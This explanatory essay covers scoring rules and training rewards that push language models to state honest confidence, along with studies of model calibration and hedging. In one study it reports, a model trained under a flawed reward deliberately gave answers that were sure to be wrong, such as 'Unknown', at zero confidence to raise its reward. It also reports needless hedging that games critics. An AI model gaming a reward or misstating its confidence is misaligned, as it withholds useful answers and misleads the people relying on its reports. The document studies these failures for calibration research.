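Critics can reward honesty most directly when the true answer is available. A scoring rule scores a stated confidence against what turned out to be true. The rule is "proper" if people get their best expected score by stating their real confidence.

The squared-gap score that ConfidenceBench uses is called the Brier score, and it is proper. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. If the writer claims a confidence of q, the expected penalty is

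p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The writer can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when q = p. If "47.3%" has a 5% chance of being right, a writer who reports 5% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.05, while one who reports 95% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.86.

For ranges, Qin and Andriushchenko use a version of the interval score, which Robert Winkler published in 1972:

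score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the truth falls outside it.

Lower scores are better. The symbol α is the intended chance that the range misses the true value. An 80% range has α = 0.2, so each percentage point of error adds 10 points to the score.

Suppose the true share of clinics is 60%. The range from 33% to 67% contains it, so its penalty is just its width, 34. The bare figure "47.3%" has no width but misses by 12.7 points, so its penalty is ten times that, 127. The table adds two other replies. Its last column gives the average penalty under the writer's beliefs as set out earlier, with the 10% chance on each side of the range spread evenly.

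| Reply | Cost if the truth is 60% | Cost if the truth is 47.3% | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "47.3%" | 127 | 0 | 135 |
| "40% to 55%" | 65 | 15 | 88 |
| "33% to 67%" | 34 | 34 | 67 |
| "0% to 100%" | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The invented figure can still score better than the honest range by luck, whenever the truth lies within 3.4 points of 47.3%, which has about a 16% chance given the writer's own beliefs. On average, though, its penalty is twice that of the honest range, and also larger than the penalty for saying that the share could be anything.

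The writer's honest 80% range gets the best score. Raising its upper limit by one point always loses the writer one point, but avoids losing ten if the truth is higher still, so it is worthwhile as long as there is more than a 10% chance that the truth lies above the limit. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so the best range leaves out a 10% chance on each side.

The critic has to fix α in advance, because a writer who could choose it would pick a large value, which reduces the penalty for errors and encourages narrow ranges.

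### How good models' ranges are

Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 models on 1,000 forecasting questions and let them search news articles. The models' 90% ranges should have contained the true value 90% of the time. The rate was 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. The models did worst on large quantities, and when the true value was above 100,000, most models' ranges contained it less than 65% of the time.

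The ranges were still somewhat informative, because every model tended to give wider ones when its estimates were less accurate. Newer models also generally did better than older ones from the same company, so the latest may have narrowed the gap. These were forecasts, and models' uncertainty estimates might be better or worse for existing facts.

Epstein and colleagues corrected their models' narrow ranges by first measuring how far the true answers to a set of test questions fell outside those ranges. They then widened both ends of every new range by the amount that would have included the required share of those answers. For 99% ranges, this cut the average interval score by more than half, so the improvement in accuracy outweighed the extra width.

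### Training models to report their confidence

Developers can also build a proper scoring rule into training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state a confidence q with each answer. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

R = c − (q − c)².

If the model's stated confidence equals an answer's chance p of being right, the answer gains p on average from the first term and loses p(1 − p) from the second. That leaves p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore gains nothing by choosing a worse answer whose chance of being right is easier to estimate.

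The main test used questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary right-or-wrong training and 0.03 with the new reward, and the model trained with the new reward answered almost as many questions correctly (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.40 without either kind of training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward. Ordinary training had apparently made the model's confidence less reliable on unfamiliar questions.

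Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that this kind of reward can fail if it weights confidence too heavily. Doubling the second term changes the expected reward for an honest answer to p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below one half. A model can then score higher by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and claiming no confidence in it, which earns zero.

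This happened in a similar test, where a small Qwen model answered 21.0% of the hardest questions correctly after ordinary training and 20.3% with the original reward, but only 9.6% with the doubled penalty. Under rewards with this flaw, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

The bigger limitation for fabricated precision is that these rewards treat every answer as either right or wrong. A model could learn to write "47.3%, and I am 5% sure of it", which is well calibrated but useless. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks the necessary information should say so with full confidence or offer a guess with almost none. Training on the interval score would instead teach a model to give a range. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their version of the score as a training reward, but they haven't tried it.

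*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the reward to several possible answers, which is closer to what a model needs to give an honest range.

### How much a hedge tells the reader

Most memos express doubt in words, but models' words are less informative than their numbers could be. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, both in full and with a key detail missing. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

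The same hedging phrase can also reflect different levels of confidence on different types of question. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated models' confidence from how often their repeated answers agreed, then averaged it for each hedging phrase. For GPT-5, these averages were off by 0.11 on new questions of the same type and by 0.26 on other types, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reader who learned what GPT-5 means by "probably" in one subject could therefore be misled in another.

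Telling the model the probability doesn't fully solve this. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions and had them choose from fixed lists of phrases, such as "very likely" and "highly uncertain". The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again, but they sometimes chose a stronger phrase for a smaller number, especially when describing how uncertain a prediction was. Giving them summary statistics didn't fix the problem.

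Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, separate estimating confidence from choosing the words to express it. Their method estimates the model's confidence and corrects it using questions with known answers. It then finds hedging phrases that AI evaluators associate with that level of confidence, and a model rewrites the answer to include one. This improved calibration by up to 58% when the test questions resembled those used for the correction. For a single memo, it is simpler to give the confidence as a number, such as "80% sure".

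### Objections

Most questions that come up in a memo have no answer key, so scoring can only build a habit on questions with known answers, and that habit has to carry over to the rest. The results of Damani and colleagues suggest that it partly does, since the gap of 0.03 in the main test grew to 0.21 on other questions. A developer could get closer to the real task by collecting published surveys of clinics, withholding the results from the writer, and scoring its ranges against them. Forecasts can also supply test questions, because their answers become known later.

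A writer can also game a critic who rewards hedges by hedging needlessly. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, only 14% of the facts that GPT-4 hedged in long answers were ones it didn't know. A critic who gives credit for every "approximately" would encourage more needless hedging. A proper scoring rule discourages it by penalising unnecessary doubt as well as false confidence. But a critic without the answer can't apply such a rule, so it has to ask what the doubt or the range is based on.

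Readers may want a best guess, which the memo can give alongside its range. Qin and Andriushchenko used a prompt that asks for a middle estimate as well as the two limits. When asked for Montreal's population in 2027, GPT-5.1 estimated about 4.76 million and gave a plausible range of 4.52 to 4.96 million, without being told to provide both.
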